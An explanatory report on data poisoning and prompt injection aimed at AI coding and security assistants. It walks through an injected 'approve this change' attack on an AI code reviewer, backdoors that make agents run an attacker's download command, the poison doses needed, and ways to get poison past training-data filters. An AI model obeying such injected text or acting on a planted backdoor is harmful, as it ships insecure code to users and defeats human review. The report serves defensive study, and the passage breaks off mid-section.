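# Data poisoning and prompt injection against AI systems used in software development and security work: how well filters and defences hold up

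## Data poisoning and prompt injection, and the AI systems they threaten

Data poisoning and prompt injection are attacks that use text to manipulate AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a running system reads (a file, a log entry, a web page, the output of another program), and the system follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker can do either without a break-in, by leaving text where the AI system, or the company that trains it, will pick it up.

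Both attacks do the most damage when a system reads text from strangers and can also act. Such systems are now used in much of software development and security operations, which is the work of watching logs and alerts, investigating incidents and responding to attacks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, write code, review other people's code, sort security alerts and analyse suspicious programs. Some also make decisions. The code-hosting site GitHub announced on 1 September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that its AI assistant, Copilot, could approve pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Many projects require an approval before a change can merge. GitHub left the feature off by default and lets administrators restrict it to certain files.

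Other organisations are also reducing human review of code changes. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), an AI reviewer can approve maintainers' changes to PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, and Meta automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write that the team at Anthropic aims to minimise human review time without increasing the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo.

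### From web text to working assistant

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the numbers inside the program, called parameters. It happens in stages, and outsiders can contribute text at each one.

In pretraining, the developer collects text from across the public internet and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts that text well. Anyone who keeps a blog may therefore be writing training data, as Anthropic pointed out when it published a poisoning experiment in October 2025. No staff could read all the text collected. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Some datasets are lists of web addresses,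 so an attacker may also be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what they serve.

Fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on a much smaller set of good example answers, then ask people to compare pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. Outsiders have fewer opportunities to tamper with this data, though Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately gather it from many contributors. Many companies also start from a model that somebody else trained, and they inherit any earlier tampering with it. Researchers have found backdoors (hidden behaviours) that survive later fine-tuning.

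Once a model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed while it reads new text. The application's developer supplies standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user adds a request, and the surrounding software may add documents it has looked up. If the system has tools, the model can also produce a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a file, fetch a page or use another program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A system that runs in this loop is an agent. A coding agent runs it inside a code repository, with a developer's permissions. A tool result can put an outsider's text directly into the model's input, so the outsider no longer has to influence the model through a small share of trillions of training tokens.

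### One code reviewer, two attacks

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that reads and comments on every proposed change to the company's code and can approve changes. Each change needs one approval, which can come from the assistant. An attacker wants to get a change with a security hole into the product.

An attacker who chooses poisoning has to start long before there is a change to review. They publish material that ties a rare phrase to favourable reviews and wait for a model developer to collect it. If enough of it gets into the training data and the association survives fine-tuning, the model has a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains its trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. (Elsewhere in computer security, a backdoor is a secret way into a system.) The company tries out the assistant, finds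 its reviews sensible and gives it approval rights. Months later the bad change arrives with the phrase in a comment, and the assistant approves it.

Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents, but it only made the model output gibberish. Anthropic leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as inserting flaws in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Making an AI reviewer approve bad code on cue is closer to this harder kind of behaviour. Poisoning can also work without a rare trigger phrase. For example, an attacker might want a model to suggest one insecure way of doing a common task to everyone who asks about it.

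An attacker using prompt injection can start immediately. They submit a malicious change with a passage in a code comment or the description telling the AI assistant to approve it. The assistant has to read the passage to review the change, and if it obeys, the change is merged.

Such a passage could also sit outside the change under review. GitHub (2026) announced in June that Copilot's reviewer now reads AGENTS.md, a file of instructions in the repository it is working on. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice from July, announced the general availability of connections that bring in material from issue trackers and documentation. These features make reviews better informed, but they also let more people write what the reviewer reads. The reviewer can't simply ignore all instructions found in a repository, because those in AGENTS.md are there on purpose.

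Prompt injections and backdoors pose different problems for defenders. In an injection, the malicious instruction is in the input, where a person or program could in principle find it. With a backdoor, the input contains only the trigger, which need not look like an instruction, and the rest of the evidence is in the training data or spread across billions of model parameters.

The two attacks also differ in timing. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat favourable to the defence, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. Someone injecting instructions can wait until the defence is running, see whether an attempt works, and reword it. Injection also takes less skill and money than a backdoor and almost no knowledge of the model, as Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed in *Not what you've signed up for* when the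 attack was new. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for use against AI agents.

### Jailbreaking is a different attack

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that a jailbreaker works against the intent of the model's designer, while someone injecting prompts works against the intent of the user. The user is therefore the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, as the company is in the code review example.

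The literature uses the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that a third party plants in material the system reads. The definition above covers only the indirect kind.

A good defence against jailbreaks may do little against prompt injection. Developers train models to refuse requests that are objectionable whoever makes them, such as requests for help with weapons. An injected instruction can be an ordinary request, such as "Approve this change", that is an attack only because it came from the person who wrote the change. A defence against injection therefore has to consider where an instruction came from as well as what it asks for.

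### One stream of tokens

Language models are bad at keeping track of where text came from. A model receives the system prompt, the user's request, earlier conversation and every document or tool result as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which developers add special markers that divide the sequence into roles, such as system, user and tool, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. A model that follows instructions in a web page may have failed to recognise that the page belongs to the tool role, or it may have recognised this and followed them anyway, and its output alone does not show which. The paper finds that the first failure, role confusion, predicts when injections succeed.

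Greshake and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application looks things up on a user's behalf, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing a retrieved document becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. They noted that an injection could arrive through web pages and code repositories that a system retrieves, unsolicited emails, or text that a user copies and pastes without reading closely. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page affected the model even when the person viewing the page could not see it. The demonstrations showed that the attack could work on the systems of early 2023, but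 did not measure how often it would.

Prompt injection will remind security engineers of SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for almost thirty years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Vassilev and colleagues make the same comparison because in both cases data and instructions share a channel.

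The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C accepts that the two look alike but objects to what engineers then conclude about the fix. SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, in which the programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never treats the text as a command. This works because databases handle commands and data differently. Language models have no such distinction, because they process everything as tokens and predict the next one. Training a model to prioritise its user's instructions, or marking which passages are data, is an attempt to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

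David C proposes another comparison, the "confused deputy", an old term for a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The code-reviewing assistant fits this description well because it can approve a change that the attacker cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences.

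David C argues from how the models work that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Even if that is right, models could still get much better at telling a user's request from a stranger's. A model could learn to fail very rarely and still offer no guarantee, and whether that is good enough depends on what the system can do and how many tries an attacker gets. Pessimism about a fix is common among specialists. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation known for its rankings of software vulnerabilities, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

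### Why security work is a special case

An AI assistant that investigates attacks reads hostile text all day, while one that summarises office documents encounters it only occasionally. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes how this text gets into security logs. When an attacker probes a website, the server records the address they requested, the browser name they supplied and any username they tried. The attacker chooses all of this text and needs no account or inside access to place it in the log, because the log is meant to record suspicious requests. A single request can carry both the intrusion and a message to the model that later reads about it. Malware poses a similar problem because its author decides what text an analyst will find inside.

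Defenders cannot simply filter out everything an attacker wrote, because that text is also evidence, and without it the model would have little to investigate.

An agent that investigates incidents may need to search internal systems, and one that fixes code needs permission to change it. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct control of the agent's tools. Even a model with no tools can do harm. The one that Pandey and Bhujang tested could only label, summarise and recommend, but they argue that a wrong label or a reassuring summary can still delay the response to a real intrusion. The code reviewer can do much more harm by approving a malicious change, which may reach every customer who installs the next version, than by wrongly holding up a harmless one, which wastes a programmer's afternoon.

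### How researchers score attacks and defences

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches their goal. The choice between the two matters because a low rate per attempt can mean a much higher rate per determined attacker. If one attempt in a hundred gets past the code reviewer, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). The rate also depends on how the goal is defined. Pandey and Bhujang count a summary that leaves out the intrusion as a success for the attacker, even if the model never calls the event harmless. A stricter definition would have produced lower numbers from the same outputs.

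A filter or detector is also scored on its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. When nearly everything is harmless, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the company's programmers submit 10,000 harmless changes a year and five malicious ones, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will raise about a hundred false alarms and at most five true ones. Security teams will probably see a higher rate, because their ordinary work is full of text that resembles an attack. For example, a programmer who adds test cases to an injection detector will submit a file full of injections.

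Both scores depend on which attacks the researchers tried. An adaptive attack is one designed, or repeatedly revised, to beat the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness, and that most published tests replay a fixed collection of old attacks or run a generic attack program with little computing power. They attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. They assume an attacker who has ample computing power and, as is standard in security research, knows how the defence works. The assumption about knowledge is plausible for a commercial code reviewer, because the attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on it.

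## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Until late 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually measured the poison as a share of the whole. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their attacker 0.1% of the data in a 2024 experiment. This measure made large models seem safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more documents to reach the same share. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters would be trained on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. If each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, 0.1% of the data is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, it is more than six million, and few attackers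 could get a developer to collect that much of their text.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poisoned share of the training data determines an attack's success in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In this experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor with 250 documents. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. If the poisoned share determined success, the largest model should have needed more than 20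 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic says the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the results. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down.

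No model reliably picked up the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of all four sizes did, and their perplexity rose by more than 200. In Anthropic's charts, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The poisoned share of the largest model's training data follows from three numbers:

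- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That share is about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 22 times the larger model's share, but did no more damage.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made an open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. During training, a model processes examples in batches and updates its parameters after each batch. Poisoned examples were each less effective when many were packed into one batch, and the researchers suspect that a model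 needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

Clean text does not dilute poison that relies on a trigger. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. For poison without a trigger, the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still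 has to consider what percentage of the data to poison.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training undoes

The count also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these runs was

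attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and k the number of poisoned ones. The curve is too rough to predict exact doses, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. But it implies that a dataset 100 times larger, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, requires only about 17% more poison for the same 80% success.

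The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. When they cut it to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Targeted training worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, though the defender in that test had the advantage of knowing which bad behaviour to train against.

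The main experiment differs from an attack on a real product in its simple backdoor and modest model sizes. The team also did not turn the 72 models into assistants, so it could not tell whether those backdoors would have survived the process.

### Backdoors that run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic attack. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one try produced a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server.

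They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can turn up in the victim's own request without any help from the attacker. The attack success rates, as a share of prompts after all the clean training, were:

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
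|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a company that tried one out would have had no reason to suspect it.

These figures came from large doses of around 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. That result came from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Still, the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught Souly's models to produce gibberish. Teaching a model to run a command on cue seems to take a much larger dose, at least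 if the backdoor has to survive the training that turns the model into an agent. The file-path trigger might need less, since it worked far better at a dose of 0.1%, but Hu and colleagues did not test it at lower doses.

The table also doesn't show whether the dose stays constant as training data grows, because all three models read the same amount of text. It does suggest that larger models retain a backdoor better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse when the goal was to make models favour one company over a competitor. At 0.1% poison, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank that 19-point gap to less than 3 points, but it shrank a similar gap in their smallest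 model (65 million parameters) only to about 7 points. It is too early to say that larger models are generally more vulnerable to poisoning.

### Getting text into the training data

A small amount of poisoned data helps an attacker only if a developer collects it. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned data included was always a bigger obstacle than producing enough of it, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

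In 2023 Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison training data: buying expired domains that datasets still listed, and editing Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest model's data. But both methods depend on a few known sources, which a developer can monitor or exclude. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

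Graf and colleagues asked whether an outsider could poison those ordinary pages through their comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. To avoid spamming real websites, they put their poison into saved copies, then ran the copies through text-extraction software and Dolma 3's filters, which together removed most of it. They estimate that 0.13% of attempts across all kinds of pages would end up in the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Automated tools can post on that scale. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,000 pages by the same figures.

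These numbers probably make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments supply much less poisoned data than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also could not tell from archived pages which sites block automated posting. They found that online advertisements, another way to put text on a stranger's page, would not work because Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load.

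Attackers could get poisoned code into training data by buying GitHub stars, the site's version of a "like", because developers of code models often pick training repositories by their stars. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *You Autocomplete Me* that 600 stars were then enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and that several websites offered to sell them.

### Teaching a model to suggest insecure code

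Schuster and colleagues tested poisoning on autocompletion, in which a model suggests how to finish the line a programmer is typing. They trained a system based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2,800 popular repositories and added at least 800 poisoned files for each attack. One attack promoted ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so repetition in the data remains visible. In the test files, ECB went from never being the system's top suggestion to always being it, with no drop in the system's overall accuracy.

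Other attacks were less successful. With an older type of model, ECB never became the top suggestion. Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the insecure suggestions to particular projects by including text typical of those projects' files in the poisoned files. For each project, they used 3,000 poisoned files and 3,000 decoys with secure code. ECB became the top suggestion in about half of the targeted files, but also in 22% of other files.

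Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, used newer models and less poison. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned, all copies of 10 originals. Averaged over four kinds of security flaw, the attacker's insecure code appeared in at least one of the model's ten suggestions for about 42% of prompts. When they doubled the number of files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the figure was about 36%. Tripling the number of files, which they tried for one of the flaws, hardly changed the success rate. This did not surprise them, since researchers already knew that large language models memorise rare items in their training data. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern in pretraining. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less affected, at about 35%.

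Part of that success was not due to the poisoned data, because the model already made two of the four mistakes occasionally. The attack was least successful on the flaw whose insecure code was rarest in public repositories, with seven occurrences in 18,310. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs may therefore depend on how much the insecure code differs from what the model would otherwise write.

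*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that is harder to notice than earlier ones, the formatting style of the programmer's existing code. Many projects enforce one style with automatic tools, so the trigger is present whenever their programmers ask the model for help. When the style matched, a poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of cases. In this scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open model on nearly 20,000 samples built for that one flaw, then publishes it as a secure coding model, without having to get anything into a web crawl. The result therefore shows a risk to companies that download models from unknown publishers, but it doesn't indicate how much poisoned web text would have the same effect.

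All of these attacks taught the model to reproduce a known kind of mistake, which a security scanner or an experienced reviewer might recognise. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoning can make a coding agent invent subtle flaws tailored to each code base it edits.

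## What filters on web-scale training data catch and miss

Web text passes through a series of filters before a developer trains on it, and poisoned text has to get through all of them. Most developers keep their filters private, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the ones the Allen Institute for AI used to build Dolma 3, the training data for its Olmo 3 model. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and used about 3.15 billion of them, or 1.2%.

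The institute chose these filters to remove spam, junk and repetition. They discard almost 99% of the documents, but an attacker can still write a poisoned document that passes. The filters measure how a document looks, where it came from and how closely it resembles other documents, and a poisoned document can do well on all three.

### The stages of a filtering pipeline

A saved web page mixes the article with menus, scripts and advertisements. Text-extraction software pulls out the readable part, and developers can choose what it keeps. The extractor used for Dolma 3 keeps most comments, while the one used for *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, was set to drop them. Dropping comments should stop most poison posted in them, without anyone having to judge which comments are malicious. It also removes every genuine comment, and it does not stop poison on pages that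 the attacker owns.

Developers then remove pages with suspicious URLs. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) checks each page's domain against a blocklist and searches the full URL for banned words. The word searches removed less than 0.1% of the text in one large sample. The lists used for Dolma 3 cover spam and adult content, so they would miss a poisoned comment on a respectable news site or a poisoned page on a new domain with an innocent name.

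Simple counting rules, known as heuristics, remove far more. For Dolma 3, the steps up to this point removed the following shares of the original 252.6 billion documents:

| Step | What it looks at | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists | Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length rules | Very short or very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | Too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
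| Repetition rules | Text repeated within a document | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases | 2.8% |
| Language identification | Probability that the text is English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Many capitalised words and other odd patterns | 3.7% |

A small classifier identifies each document's language, and the pipeline keeps documents that score above 65% for English. An attacker who writes ordinary English paragraphs will satisfy most of these rules without trying. The institute has also released its tools, so anyone can test a draft before posting it.

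Deduplication in Dolma 3 removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents left after earlier filtering, and then near-copies, which made up 23% of the rest. A final step cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. An attacker who posts the same document 250 times will therefore probably end up with only one copy in the training data. But an attacker can use a language model to write many different documents. Hu and colleagues had one write poisoned text using 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles, which gives 500,000 combinations. They added the results to a dataset that somebody else had already filtered, so they did not test whether deduplication would have caught any.

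The last stage is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and the bad examples were a sample of web pages. Within each topic, the institute discarded the 40% of documents with the lowest scores and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A poisoned page written as a clear, helpful answer could therefore appear in the training data several times.

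A document can score highly and still contain false claims. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment claiming there is no gravity in Australia scored about 300 times the pass mark for its topic.

Intent is even harder to measure than truth, because an attacker and an honest writer can produce the same sentence. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poison as routine notes about software changes, each linking a kind of file path to a command, as real notes also do. The harm comes from what a model learns from many such notes, so a filter that scores one document at a time has little evidence of the attack.

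### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues measured how many of the comments they planted in saved web pages would survive Dolma 3's pipeline. They split the attacker's chance of success into three parts:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extractor keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The extractor kept 71.9% of the comments. After that, 28.8% of pages survived the heuristic rules, 40.4% survived the language filters and 47.1% survived the quality filter. These figures cannot all be shares of the same starting number, since a later stage cannot have more survivors than an earlier one. Graf and colleagues ran the filters in sequence, and each rate is the share of pages reaching that stage that got through it. It is therefore correct to multiply them:

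0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters, which matches the total Graf and colleagues report. After subtracting the comments lost in extraction, about 3.9% of the comments planted on suitable pages would reach the training data.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but mostly for reasons other than the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, the filters removed 92.8% of pages, which was not significantly different. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. This would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline.

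An attacker might do better by choosing pages more carefully, because Dolma 3 is public and anyone can see which sites have passed its filters before. Graf and colleagues point out that this openness helps attackers, but they did not measure how much it would raise the survival rate.

Deduplicating whole documents had no effect on how many of the comments survived in their test. The step that cuts repeated passages would probably miss the comments too, because they averaged well under 500 bytes.

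Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and this newer technique does remove certain kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini on four kinds, using at least 257 poisoned documents of each. Random characters following a trigger, similar to the poison in the 250-document experiment, survived in 1.2% of documents. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In a third kind, meant to make a model give harmful answers after a trigger, 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did. Rewriting should work much better against gibberish than against poison written as plain statements, because it removes strings that no normal writer would use but keeps the meaning of ordinary sentences.

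### Deliberately faulty code and endless mazes

Some people already feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers deliberately, usually because they object to the companies' use of their work. Website owners can redirect crawlers to Poison Fountain, a web service that generates new text and code containing errors each time a crawler requests a page. Other tools, known as crawler traps or tarpits, waste crawlers' time by leading them through an endless maze of generated pages.

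In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the output of these tools would get through public filtering pipelines. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, about half of them code. They checked a sample of 322 by hand and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. The most common defect was broken logic. In one program, two branches were swapped, so the program wrote an empty value whenever it had real data to save.

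Poison Fountain's code went through the filtering pipeline built for StarCoder2, an open code model. The pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the audited documents that survived, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline had no basis for rejecting them, since 99.7% of the code was syntactically valid.

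StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories, but Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers. An attacker would therefore have to upload the code to a site such as GitHub before it could enter this pipeline. Zhang and colleagues found a tool that already automates this step.

How much of the text survived varied much more. Zhang and colleagues tried the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines, each named after the dataset it produces. They ran ordinary web pages and real technical documentation through the same filters for comparison.

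| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine, a crawler trap | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM pipeline rejects most text of any kind, so the DCLM column doesn't show that it is good at catching poison. It rejected almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted. When Zhang and colleagues tested DCLM's quality classifier on its own, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

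FineWeb's result has a similar explanation. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed real documentation even more often. Of the 27 hand-checked text documents that FineWeb kept, 23 were defective.

Formatting made the biggest difference for one crawler trap, which a blogger had built. Its archived pages survived FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time and C4's 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout, filled it with their own computer-generated nonsense and changed one feature at a time:

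| Change to the page | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links on each page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the nonsense when it had full stops and 16.4% when it didn't. The extra links affected only C4's results, because FineWeb's text extractor removes lists of links before the other filters run. C4 also rejected about half the pages because they happened to contain words on its banned list. The program that generated the nonsense had been trained on Charles Darwin's writing about sexual selection.

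Documents from published poisoning attacks survived filtering about as often as clean ones. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned documents from three attacks, including TrojanPuzzle (described in the previous section), with their originals. Survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned versions sometimes survived more often.

A language model could in principle read each document and look for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether six models could find the defects that human annotators had marked. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. The six models were small or older, and the best ones available in late 2026 might do better.

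Judging from public records, very little of this material has reached real training data so far. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the sites that Zhang and colleagues traced, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched two of the crawls that went into the released FineWeb dataset, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from a maze. They did not train a model on any of the material, so their study doesn't show whether it would do harm. Poison Fountain's errors also differ from one document to the next, whereas every document in a backdoor attack trains the model on the same association.

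Neither study tested a private pipeline, and a large AI company may have filters that would catch more.

### How much a filter raises the attacker's costs

If an attacker needs 250 documents to arrive and a share s survives, they must plant about 250/s. For the survival rates above, that gives:
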